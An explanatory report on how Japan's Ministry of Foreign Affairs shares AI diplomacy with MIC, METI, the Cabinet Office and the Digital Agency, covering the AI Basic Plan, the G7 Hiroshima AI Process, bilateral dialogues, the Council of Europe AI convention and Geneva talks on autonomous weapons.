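# Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the division of AI diplomacy among Japanese ministries

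## Which ministry does what in Japan's AI diplomacy

Japan's AI diplomacy is its government's work on artificial intelligence with foreign governments and international organisations. This includes summit declarations, United Nations talks, training programmes and help for Japanese AI companies selling abroad. Five bodies do most of this work. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) negotiates for the country and runs its embassies. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) is responsible for telecommunications and much of Japan's international AI policy work. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) handles industrial policy, including policy for the AI industry. The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, coordinates policy across ministries. The Digital Agency, created in 2021, handles data and the government's own computer systems.

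MOFA's mandate comes from the MOFA Establishment Act (Government of Japan's *外務省設置法* (1999)). As originally worded, Article 4 has 29 items, five of which bear on AI. Item 2, in translation, is "negotiation and cooperation with foreign governments" on behalf of the Government of Japan. Item 3 is participation, as the government's representative, in the United Nations, other international bodies and international conferences. Item 4 is "the conclusion of treaties and other international agreements", and item 5 is their interpretation and implementation. Item 27 is the "handling and overall management" of external affairs not covered by the earlier items.

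A treaty is binding under international law on every state that joins it, while governments endorse a political commitment without taking on any legal duty.

The distinction matters here because the bilateral and regional AI texts discussed below are joint statements and initiatives, which are political commitments. Item 4, the strongest basis for MOFA's authority, therefore hardly applies. The items on negotiation and representation still apply, but their wording does not prevent other ministries from talking to their foreign counterparts, and MIC does so regularly.

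MIC and METI bring technical knowledge and experience in writing rules to those talks. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces the history. MIC published guidelines for AI research in 2017 and for AI use in 2019, around the time Japan was helping to draft the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. METI then took over the lead domestically and issued governance guidelines in January 2022. In June 2023 a government advisory council told the two ministries to merge their guidelines, and the combined text came out in April 2024. A foreign official who wants to know how Japan's voluntary rules work in practice can ask the ministries that wrote them.

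The Digital Agency has a smaller role abroad. Its main AI task is GENAI, a generative AI service for government staff in which about 180,000 employees are taking part. It also works on data sharing between organisations and helps promote Japanese AI overseas.

### How the ministries coordinate

On 26 December 2024 the ministries agreed to hold a joint meeting on AI strategy, under terms set out in the Cabinet Office's *AI 戦略推進関係省庁会議の開催について* (2024). The minister for science and technology policy chairs it, with the Digital Minister as adviser. Three senior officials can stand in for the chair, including the assistant chief cabinet secretary for foreign affairs, who works under the prime minister and outside MOFA.

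Under the terms as amended in May 2025, MOFA has two of the 32 ordinary seats, held by the heads of its Foreign Policy Bureau and Economic Affairs Bureau. MIC and the Digital Agency also have two seats each, and METI has one. The Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat does the administrative work. Meetings are closed as a rule, although the Cabinet Office normally publishes a summary, so outsiders have a limited ability to tell whether MOFA's two bureau chiefs shape the outcome or mostly listen.

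The Diet, Japan's parliament, then gave this coordination a legal basis by passing the AI Act on 28 May 2025. The Act is a "basic law" that sets directions for policy and contains no penalties. In slides from July 2025, the science and technology minister Minoru Kiuchi (城内 (2025), in *日本の最新の科学技術政策*) listed a stronger "command tower" with a view of the whole field among the aims of AI policy. The Act created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister heads. Every Cabinet minister belongs to it, and the foreign minister is an ordinary member. In September 2025 the Headquarters set up a panel of outside experts and a council of the relevant ministries, which appears to do much the same job as the 2024 meeting.

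The AI Act also requires an AI Basic Plan. The Cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), and replaced it on 14 July 2026. The government intends to revise the plan once a year in principle, but this revision came after less than seven months. Jiji Press's *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the early revision to rapid technical change, including the launch of Claude Mythos by the American company Anthropic, and to the growing threat of cyberattacks.

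### What the Basic Plan leaves to MOFA

The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) is the best available guide to which ministry does what, because it assigns ministries to each measure and marks a lead where several share the work. The table covers the plan's measures that have a clear international component.

| Work abroad | Lead | Others taking part |
|---|---|---|
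| Helping the AI industry, including infrastructure, expand overseas | MOFA | Digital Agency, MIC, METI |
| Building AI ecosystems jointly with Global South countries | MOFA | Cabinet Office, Digital Agency, MIC, education ministry, METI |
| International talks on military AI | MOFA | Defense ministry |
| Cooperation with Southeast Asia and the Global South, including through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | MIC | MOFA, METI |
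| Projects through an expert centre in Tokyo under the Global Partnership on AI | MIC | None |
| International technical standards at ISO and IEC | METI | None |
| The network of AI safety institutes and promotion of the Hiroshima AI Process | Cabinet Office | MIC, MOFA, METI, others |
| An international network of trustworthy AI ecosystems | Cabinet Office | MIC, MOFA, education ministry, METI |
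| An AI summit in Japan | Cabinet Office | MOFA, others |
| Cyber defence against AI-assisted attacks, including work with foreign agencies | Cabinet Secretariat | Eleven bodies, including MOFA |

(The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's set of voluntary principles for advanced AI, begun under Japan's 2023 presidency, and the Friends Group consists of the countries and regions that support it.)

MOFA leads on selling Japanese AI abroad, working with developing countries, and military AI. These areas suit a ministry with embassies, an aid budget and responsibility for security policy. It plays a supporting role on civilian AI governance, even though much of that governance happens in the kind of international forums that item 3 of its Establishment Act describes.

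MOFA's three lead roles were already in the draft of the first plan, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, which went to the Headquarters in December 2025. That draft also named MOFA in four supporting roles. The corresponding draft of July 2026, also titled *人工知能基本計画（案）*, names it in seven, adding the AI summit, cyber defence and support for innovative AI companies, but gives it no new lead.

The ministry that leads a task in the plan is also not necessarily the one with the budget for it. MIC has asked for 23.2 billion yen in the 2027 budget for a "digital corridor" of communications infrastructure across the Indo-Pacific, an idea that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi launched in Hanoi in May 2026. The corridor's subsea cables and optical networks are at least closely related to the "AI infrastructure" whose export MOFA is supposed to lead.

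### MOFA's own AI staff

The 2025 organisation chart published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat shows no MOFA division with AI in its title. The Economic Diplomacy Strategy Division, in the Economic Affairs Bureau, handles much of the ministry's AI diplomacy. The whole bureau has 167 staff in a ministry of 6,754, of whom 3,774 serve abroad. The chart doesn't give a headcount for the division or for its staff who work on AI.

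The ministry's presentation of AI reflects the subject's place in an economic bureau. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' March 2026 paper *我が国が優位性を持つ技術力、イノベーション力の外交的な後押し*, the bureau described its job as giving diplomatic support to technologies in which Japan has an edge. Its tools are leaders' meetings, the embassy network and development aid, and it promised to link them with other ministries' programmes. One proposal still under study would bring AI students, researchers and officials from the Global South to Japanese universities and companies. On a smaller scale, the ministry already invited AI policymakers from seven countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam, to Japan for a week in March 2026.

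The larger change is in the embassies. In November 2025 MOFA began choosing an AI officer for each of 156 embassies and 11 delegations to international organisations, according to Asia News Network's *‘AI officials’ to be assigned to Japan’s embassies to gather information* (2025), which carried a report from the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. The officers collect information on what other countries are doing, promote bilateral cooperation, help Japanese AI businesses expand and take part in discussions on humanitarian rules for military AI. (The organisation chart has 195 embassies, but that total includes posts that an embassy in another country covers, which probably explains the gap.)

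No other Japanese ministry has a network on that scale, and information from 167 posts could be very useful to MIC and METI, depending on who the officers are. The report does not describe the positions as new or the officers as technical specialists, and most seem more likely to be serving diplomats who have taken on AI alongside their other subjects. MOFA does have some technical staff, including about 100 science and technology attachés worldwide and science fellows at six missions.

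### Southeast Asia and India

The Japan-ASEAN AI Co-Creation Initiative, launched at a summit with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations on 26 October 2025, is a useful test of the division because three ministries put their names to it. MOFA, MIC and METI jointly issued the outline, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (2025), a single page with four pillars:

- joint development of AI solutions to social problems, partly through the private-sector schemes of Japan's aid agency, JICA
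- help with national AI strategies and laws, and cooperation through the Friends Group
- training, job matching and cooperation on safety, including cybersecurity
- research on AI models for local languages and cultures, and support for sharing data

The outline does not specify which ministry runs which pillar. The Basic Plan gives a rough indication, linking the Friends Group to MIC and joint development with the Global South to MOFA, which also coordinates aid policy under its Establishment Act. METI's interest is the stated aim of opening markets for Japanese companies. But responsibilities overlap under the plan. MIC leads on cooperation with ASEAN and other Global South countries, and MOFA leads on building AI ecosystems with Global South countries, so a training course in Jakarta could fall under either heading. A joint text is a sensible way to handle a subject with two lead ministries,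 but it leaves unclear which is accountable for the results.

MOFA more clearly leads AI diplomacy with India. The two governments launched an AI cooperation initiative in August 2025, and their foreign ministers agreed in January 2026 to start a strategic dialogue under it. The first round took place on 21 and 22 April in Mumbai and Bengaluru. According to MoneyWorks4Me's *India, Japan hold first AI Strategic Dialogue to advance AI Cooperation Initiative* (2026), Takahiro Hanada, MOFA's deputy assistant minister for cyber security, co-chaired for Japan, opposite an Indian official for cyber diplomacy. So even within MOFA, more than one division works on AI.

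### Two channels to France

France is the harder test, since MOFA and MIC each have a channel to Paris and both channels cover AI.

On 1 April 2026 Takaichi and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to create a high-level AI dialogue between Japan and France. Under their joint statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) as *人工知能（AI）分野における協力に関する日仏共同声明*, Japan sends a deputy of vice-ministerial level and France an official of permanent-secretary rank, and other officials join as the agenda requires. The agenda covers international governance, the security risks of powerful models, military AI, dual-use technology, supply chains, research, and help for third countries. The leaders did not specify which ministries would take part, but MOFA's official summary, *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）* (2026), names its Economic Diplomacy Strategy Division, which suggests that MOFA runs the Japanese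 side.

MIC has long held talks on information and communications technology with the French economy ministry. The 24th round, in Tokyo on 5 November 2026, covered 5G and 6G networks, AI security, quantum technology and the protection of young people online. On AI security, Japan reported on the Hiroshima AI Process and on its own measures, while France explained its work on trustworthy AI and the results of the G7 digital ministers' meetings. The two sides announced no new agreement or joint project, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催* (2026), and plan to meet again in 2027.

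On most subjects the ministries appear to specialise, since MIC has no reason to discuss autonomous weapons with the French and a senior diplomat has little to add on 6G. But the two agendas overlap on AI security, the Hiroshima AI Process and protecting minors. MIC's item in the previous round, in December 2024, was simply "AI". It has since moved towards security, whereas one might have expected it to move away if the ministries had divided the field after the April statement. The most likely reason for this shift is that the G7 digital ministers, whose meetings MIC attends, had chosen AI security and young people online as their two subjects in October.

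It is too early to judge whether the overlap does any harm. *AI Diplomacy*, an overview on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the first round of the dialogue with India, but for France it lists only the agreement to hold one. There is no sign that the two channels contradict each other, and no public evidence that they share papers or agree on their agendas in advance. The clause that lets other officials join the high-level dialogue would be an easy remedy if MIC officials attend when AI security is discussed.

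Japan's contacts with Germany follow a similar pattern. MIC held the ninth round of its digital talks with Germany in Berlin on 8 September 2026, with AI on the agenda. Seven weeks later, Takaichi and Chancellor Friedrich Merz issued declarations on economic security and on advanced technologies, including AI (Jiji Press, *Japanese, German Leaders Adopt Economic Security Declaration*, 2026).

### Expertise and fragmentation

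The CSIS paper, part of a series by Japanese foreign policy scholars, sharply criticizes this arrangement. It argues that only MIC and METI have any expertise in AI technology within the government, and that even theirs is limited. The Cabinet Office, which is supposed to write strategy for all the ministries, depends on staff on short transfers, mostly from those two. The paper attributes the repeated rewriting of Japan's AI strategy between 2017 and 2022 to this structure. Lifetime employment makes the shortage of expertise hard to fix, since officials with technical knowledge rarely join mid-career. The paper also warns that the new Headquarters could add another set of divisions within the Cabinet, where it says fewer are needed.

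If this argument is right, MOFA has the mandate to negotiate but lacks the expertise, and the Cabinet Office gets its own expertise from officials seconded from two of the ministries it coordinates. Secondment helps because an official from MIC knows whom to call there. But it leaves the Cabinet Office with few people of its own who can judge between MIC, METI and MOFA when they disagree, and seconded officials take what they have learned with them when they leave.

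The government has done a fair amount since. By June 2026 it had a minister of state for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, who appears in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要* (2026), the minutes of the expert panel. In the second Basic Plan, the Cabinet promised to strengthen the Headquarters' secretariat and recruit more technical staff for the Japan AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI systems. MOFA has its embassy officers. The plan also names a lead for nearly every shared measure, which is an improvement on a general instruction to cooperate.

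Events have tended to support the paper's point about fragmentation, however. In July 2026 the government decided to turn an existing council on digital and fiscal reform into a new body that will overhaul the legal framework for AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). The plan also provides for an AI and digital reform team in the Cabinet Secretariat to coordinate across ministries, whereas the secretariat officials in the June minutes all come from the Cabinet Office. Both new bodies have mainly domestic work to do, so the direct effect on diplomacy may be small. But a foreign government that wants to know who in Tokyo can settle a question about AI regulation now has one more office to consider.

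The complaint about staff is harder to check because the June minutes list four secretariat officials by name and Cabinet Office title but don't include which ministry each came from or when each will return.

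## Summits and the split between leaders' and ministers' talks

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the European Union also takes part, negotiates on AI at two levels. Presidents and prime ministers issue texts at their annual summit and sometimes between summits, while digital ministers hold their own meetings and issue their own texts. A MOFA diplomat runs Japan's part of the leaders' talks, and MIC runs most of its part of the ministers' talks.

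### The sherpa's job

A sherpa is the senior official who negotiates a summit's agenda and texts on a leader's behalf. The Japan Times (2023) reported before the Hiroshima summit that the G7's sherpas start meeting at the beginning of the year. This gives them several rounds of talks to settle differences before the leaders arrive.

Japan's sherpa that year was Keiichi Ono, MOFA's Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs. In an article on the summit, Ono (2023) described a sherpa as the prime minister's "personal representative". He was also Japan's G20 sherpa, according to the Embassy of Japan in India, which he later headed. For the first half of 2022 he had run the Economic Affairs Bureau, which now handles much of MOFA's AI diplomacy.

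Takeshi Akahori had taken over as Senior Deputy Minister by July 2025, when he lectured on the G7 summit and economic diplomacy, according to APIC's *The 419th Lecture Meeting Regarding Global Issues* (2025). He still held the post in February 2026, when he stood in for the foreign minister at a trade meeting, according to MOFA's *The 1st G7 Trade Ministers' Meeting (Online)* (2026). Ono was also the sherpa while he held the post, so Akahori very probably was too.

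The officials who prepare the digital ministers' meetings have a narrower job. They work for a minister, negotiate in a G7 working group on digital and technology policy, and can spend years on one subject. A sherpa has to cover AI alongside trade, energy, wars and other subjects the leaders want to discuss. The sherpa can influence how much space AI gets in a leaders' text and what the leaders ask of their ministers, but presumably needs MIC's help with the technical detail.

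### The Hiroshima AI Process, step by step

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, about six weeks before the digital ministers met in Takasaki. Between then and December, the ministers and the leaders took turns issuing texts, three each.

| Date in 2023 | Who issued the text | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Digital ministers | To create a G7 forum on generative AI |
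| 20 May | Leaders | To have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process |
| 7 September | Digital ministers | An interim statement |
| 30 October | Leaders | Principles and a code of conduct for AI developers |
| 1 December | Digital ministers | A full policy framework and a work plan |
| 6 December | Leaders | To endorse the ministers' results |

The substance mostly came from the ministers. In April they listed five subjects for the new forum: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and the responsible use of generative AI. MIC's slides of December 2023 show that the leaders' communiqué three weeks later listed essentially the same five. The leaders added a name and a deadline, telling "relevant ministers" to run the process through a G7 working group by the end of the year, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental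 body that runs practical AI projects.

Ministers then met online in September and informally in Kyoto in October, and the G7 agreed draft principles for public comment. The leaders published the finished principles on 30 October, together with the code of conduct. The 11 principles for organisations that develop advanced AI include finding and reducing risks before release, reporting publicly on what a system can and can't do, and developing watermarks or similar tools that let people identify AI-generated content. The principles and code are the best-known products of the process, and they carry the leaders' authority even though much of the preparation took place in the digital ministers' channel.

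In the G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process (2023), the leaders also gave ministers until the end of the year to finish the wider framework and write a work plan. They asked the ministers to consult governments, companies, academics and civil society outside the G7.

MIC, METI and the Digital Agency jointly held the meeting that did this, on 1 December. MIC's minister, Junji Suzuki, chaired the part on AI, and the Digital Minister, Taro Kono, chaired the part on data flows. MOFA was not one of the hosts. The framework has four parts:

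- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI
- principles for everyone involved with AI, which add a twelfth item, on digital literacy and sharing information about vulnerabilities, to the developers' 11
- the code of conduct
- joint projects, such as research on countering disinformation

Five days later the leaders endorsed the result. All six texts are political commitments.

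MOFA therefore influenced the process mainly through the three leaders' texts. It is hard to tell from the published versions how much Ono changed the ministers' material. But the leaders' instructions helped MIC, since a deadline from seven heads of government is a good reason for other countries' officials to finish a draft.

### From the code to the reporting framework

The process has since continued mostly in the ministers' talks. The December work plan called for a way to monitor whether companies follow the code, and in March 2024 the G7's industry, technology and digital ministers agreed to build one. This became the reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire on how AI developers apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers.

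The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, and 19 organisations supplied the first answers that April. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, a set of slides by two MIC officials (Teramura and Iida, 2025), lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the early respondents. Because the companies describe their own practices, the framework makes their claims easier to compare than to verify.

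The OECD announced a pilot of a revised version in March 2026, and the G7 digital ministers praised the revision in their declaration of 29 May. By 2 October, 31 organisations had answered version 2.0, as the editor 春夏冬 reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (2026). Only seven of them are Japanese, the same number as in the first round. But nine Japanese companies had answered the old version by November 2025, so at least two of those had not yet answered the new one.

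### Who runs the Friends Group

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Friends Group in May 2024 at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. MIC then took over. Its special policy adviser, Yoichi Iida, became the group's chair, and MIC keeps the membership list, which grew from 59 countries and regions in November 2025 to 70 by August 2026.

The group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. Iida chaired the meeting, according to MIC's slides of March 2025, and senior officials came from about 40 countries and regions. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba and the Digital Minister sent video messages, and the science and technology minister spoke at the reception. Akiko Ikuina, MOFA's parliamentary vice-minister (a junior ministerial post held by a member of parliament), gave the closing remarks, according to MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025). At the meeting, 16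 companies and organisations joined a new "Partners' Community" to support the group's work.

The second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, was much like the first. MIC hosted it with the OECD and the World Bank. MIC's minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, spoke at the opening, one of his deputies read a message from Prime Minister Takaichi, and another announced the group's Action Plan. MOFA again sent a parliamentary vice-minister, Tomoaki Shimada, to give the closing remarks. According to MOFA's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026), he called for an AI ecosystem built on trust and said Japan wanted to develop such ecosystems with partners, including in the Global South.

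Only 34 of the group's 66 members at the time took part, counting Japan, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026). Nine countries sent someone of ministerial level. Supporting the "spirit" of the process requires very little of a government, so attendance is probably a better measure of interest than membership.

The Action Plan is the clearest evidence of who does the work. It consists of voluntary activities for the following year, and MIC's summary, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, gives the organisations responsible for each:

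| Activity | Government bodies and international organisations involved |
|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD principles and the reporting framework | OECD, MIC, Thailand's foreign ministry |
| Seminars and shared information on governance and transparency | MIC, Egyptian and Singaporean agencies, two international organisations |
| Study of how different governance frameworks fit together | MIC, a Singaporean agency |
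| Shared examples of AI use for social problems | MIC, the UN Development Programme, GPAI |
| "AI Academy" courses | World Bank, MIC |
| Training for AI specialists in the Global South | JICA, the Asian Productivity Organization, GPAI |

Companies take part in three of the six activities, and a private school in South Korea has joined the study of governance frameworks. MIC has a role in every activity except the training programme, where Japan contributes through its aid agency, JICA. Japan's MOFA coordinates aid policy but has no role of its own in any of the six, although Thailand's foreign ministry does.

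MOFA may well do more for the group than this suggests. Eleven more governments joined between November 2025 and August 2026, and embassies are the obvious means of persuading them. But MIC decides what members do after they join.

### Japan at the AI summits

The AI summits are separate from the G7 summits. They began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders published their code of conduct, and continued in Seoul in May 2024. Government leaders and company executives attend, and China takes part, so Japan can't rely on its G7 partners to get the Hiroshima AI Process into the final text.

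A MOFA parliamentary vice-minister, Matsumoto, and a senior MIC official, Takuo Imagawa, represented Japan at the Paris summit of February 2025, according to MIC's slides of December 2025. It was a junior delegation, given that 31 countries sent a president, a prime minister or one of their deputies. Japan was one of 62 countries and regions to support the summit's statement, which drew on the Hiroshima AI Process among other existing work. Japan also signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI during the summit.

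At the Delhi summit a year later, the most senior Japanese participant came from neither ministry. Takaichi sent a video message and her special adviser, Yoshimasa Uno, attended in person, according to MOFA's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Takaichi promised to expand the Friends Group and said she intended to host an AI summit in Japan "at the earliest opportunity".

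UN diplomacy is closer to MOFA's usual work. Yohei Onishi, another of the ministry's parliamentary vice-ministers, spoke for the Japanese government at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to MOFA's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026), he presented the Hiroshima AI Process as the source of the first international norms for advanced AI and announced that Japan would host an AI summit.

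Onishi also met representatives of six countries and discussed subjects including the planned summit. Those from the United Arab Emirates, Spain, Canada and the Netherlands were responsible for digital policy, AI or innovation, while those from Britain and Australia came from the diplomatic side. Many governments thus send MIC's counterparts to meetings that Japan treats as MOFA's, so it is important that MOFA and MIC give them the same message.

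### The G7 in 2026

The two G7 channels diverged somewhat in 2026, under France's presidency. The Hiroshima AI Process remained central in the digital ministers' channel. MIC's state minister, Noriko Horiuchi, attended the May meeting in Paris, where the ministers welcomed the Friends Group's Action Plan and the revised reporting framework. At an online meeting on 20 October, they used the process as a basis for discussing the security of frontier AI (the most capable models). MIC's minister, now Hisayuki Fujii, told them the process had to respond quickly to new risks. He offered Japan's cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing.

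It is less clear how much the process still matters to the leaders. At their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, it already had only a supporting role in their statement on AI, which mentioned it once on building trust among businesses and consumers and once in a list of initiatives for developing countries. At the Evian summit of June 2026, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Digital ministers are not mainly responsible for either subject.

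Takaichi raised the process at Evian, during a working lunch on AI with executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. She said Japan had led international discussions through it, and also spoke about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, child safety and her plan for a summit. MOFA's summary, *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), covers only her remarks, so it is good evidence of what Japan wanted but not that the other leaders agreed.

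The sherpa matters most when leaders decide who handles the next urgent AI problem, because only the sherpa negotiates that decision for Japan. MIC can keep the Hiroshima AI Process in the digital ministers' texts, but it can't stop the leaders from giving that problem to someone else.

The G7 may yet change the arrangement. In October the digital ministers considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, but left it as an option. That work is currently split among the digital working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of financial regulators' cyber experts, and a foreign-policy group on cyber issues. As 春夏冬 points out, Japan would need to settle its own arrangements across ministries to take part in the new group from the start. MIC would have a strong claim to Japan's seat, but so would a diplomat who already works across all four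 subjects.

### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French government hosted a meeting on AI security for leaders and company executives, outside the G7. Takaichi, who joined online, warned that advanced AI was creating new dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and said that countries had to deal with them together, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

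Japan signed the resulting declaration, although it is not among the six countries listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian government noted that the text was still open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists the original six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The wording also suggests that the Canadian text is older, because it lacks a reference to "verification" found in both the Dutch text and the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

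The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to safety standards with independent evaluation, and to sharing information about serious incidents. They cited the Hiroshima process first among the earlier efforts they were building on. That was a modest success for Japan, but its value is limited because Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom were the only G7 countries to sign. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not sign.

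### Who is preparing Japan's AI summit

Takaichi repeated at the November meeting that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. She or her government had already made the offer in Delhi, Evian and Geneva, each time without giving a date.

The second Basic Plan gives the Cabinet Office the lead in preparing the summit, with MOFA among the supporting bodies. The visible division of labour has so far fitted that plan, as MOFA has promoted the idea abroad through Onishi's meetings in Geneva, while the prime minister made the decision to host. MIC ran the most recent large international AI meeting in Tokyo, which had 190 participants in March 2026, but a leaders' summit is a bigger undertaking. It also usually ends in a declaration that dozens of governments have to accept, including some that disagree sharply about AI. Negotiating that declaration is much closer to a sherpa's work than to anything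 the Cabinet Office normally does, so MOFA's role could easily grow once the government sets a date.

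## Treaties and the talks on autonomous weapons

Japan has signed one treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention, and has spent years in talks in Geneva that could produce another on autonomous weapons. Joining a treaty takes the government longer than endorsing a voluntary text like the Hiroshima code, and treaty work falls under MOFA's clearest legal mandate.

### How Japan joins a treaty

MOFA negotiates the text of a treaty, and its International Legal Affairs Bureau works out what the wording would require of Japan. The Cabinet then decides whether to sign. Article 73 of the Constitution gives the Cabinet the power to conclude treaties but requires the Diet's approval, normally in advance. If the two houses disagree, the lower house prevails. Once the Diet has approved, the Cabinet can commit Japan to the treaty by ratifying it.

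Not every binding agreement has to go through the Diet. In February 1974 the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, told a lower-house committee that the government would seek approval for three kinds:

- agreements that oblige Japan to pass a new law or keep an existing one
- agreements that oblige it to spend money the Diet has not already authorised
- politically important agreements that set basic relations between states in law and need ratification to take effect

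Meeting any one of these criteria is enough. The Cabinet can conclude other agreements alone if they stay within existing laws, budgets and treaties. The criteria don't apply to political commitments.

### The Council of Europe convention on AI

Japan is an observer at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Those members, the European Union and 11 other states, including Japan and the United States, negotiated the Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Governments that join must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, assess the risks and give people a remedy when AI violates their rights. Each government can apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks from their use of AI by other means. The convention excludes national defence, so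 it does not cover weapons.

It is unclear which Japanese officials did the drafting, although MIC and METI would have been MOFA's natural advisers. MOFA's annual Diplomatic Bluebook, *外交青書2026* (2026), records that Japan signed in February 2025 but doesn't name the negotiators.

Japan has signed but not ratified the convention, so it doesn't yet have to carry out the convention's duties on risk assessment or remedies. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must still avoid acts that would defeat the signed treaty's object and purpose.

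The government would almost certainly need the Diet's approval to ratify the convention. The AI Act, which has no penalties, might not meet the convention's requirements on its own. But even if existing privacy and administrative law already met them all, Japan would be promising to keep that law in place, which is enough under Ohira's criterion on legislation. The convention also requires ratification, and a treaty on AI and democracy could well count as politically important. Spending is a weaker ground for requiring approval because the cost to Japan is likely to be small.

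The government does not appear to have submitted the convention to the Diet in the nearly 22 months since signing. By comparison, the Diet approved Britain's entry into the trans-Pacific trade pact five months after signature and a revised trade agreement with Indonesia after eight, according to the Bluebook. But an investment agreement with Zambia, signed in the same month as the AI convention, still lacked Diet approval a year later, so the delay is not strong evidence that Japan has lost interest.

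### Who speaks for Japan in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention is a framework to which states add protocols, each covering a type of weapon. The fifth and latest dates from 2003. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a term whose definition is still in dispute. The parties work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

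Japan's permanent delegation to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva speaks for the country in the talks. Its deputy head addressed the GGE in August 2024 (Umetsu, 2024, *General statement*), and its ambassador spoke at the preparatory meeting for the 2026 Review Conference (Ichikawa, 2026). Staff from MOFA's headquarters, Defense Ministry officials and outside experts have supported the delegation.

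In Tokyo, the Conventional Arms Division in MOFA's disarmament department is the office most likely to handle autonomous weapons issues. The Explosive Weapons Monitor lists that division as Japan's contact for a declaration on a related subject, explosive weapons in cities.

The government does not publish the delegation's instructions. Japan's papers contain material that probably came from the Defense Ministry, such as plans for testing military equipment that uses AI and for training commanders. Because the Basic Plan gives MOFA the lead on military AI, most likely MOFA drafts the text and the Defense Ministry checks that it allows the weapons the ministry wants. No published document shows how they settle a disagreement.

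### What Japan accepts and rejects

The fullest account of Japan's position is its working paper of May 2024, written in reply to a UN General Assembly resolution that asked governments for their views. Japan had supported the resolution, and it made five main claims in its reply (Japan, 2024).

Japan wanted the talks to cover weapons that, once switched on, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. It opposed a definition based only on the degree of autonomy, arguing that autonomy is a matter of degree and that rules aimed at a technology could discourage civilian research.

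International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon. It requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Nobody should develop or use a weapon that can't meet these requirements.

Japan acknowledged that humanitarian law doesn't explicitly require human involvement, but argued that such involvement is necessary because only people and states can be held responsible for an attack. It said commanders need enough information about a weapon to use it as they intend, within a responsible chain of command.

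Japan does not intend to develop lethal weapons that "operate completely without human involvement", and it wants an international rule against them.

Japan considers weapons with some autonomous functions acceptable because they can reduce human error and save labour. It would limit their targets, duration, area and scale of operation, for example through mechanisms that make a weapon shut itself down.

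The claims on full and partial autonomy do not cover many of the cases in between. For example, a commander might send out a drone to find and destroy armoured vehicles. The drone chooses each target itself, while an operator watches and can call off an attack.

This drone fits Japan's description of the weapons at issue, because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. But the ban probably doesn't cover it, because the drone does not operate completely without human involvement, since a commander ordered the mission and a person can stop it. Japan would allow the drone, subject to limits on where, when and what it could attack. Japan's promise about its own weapons wouldn't stop the country from building one either.

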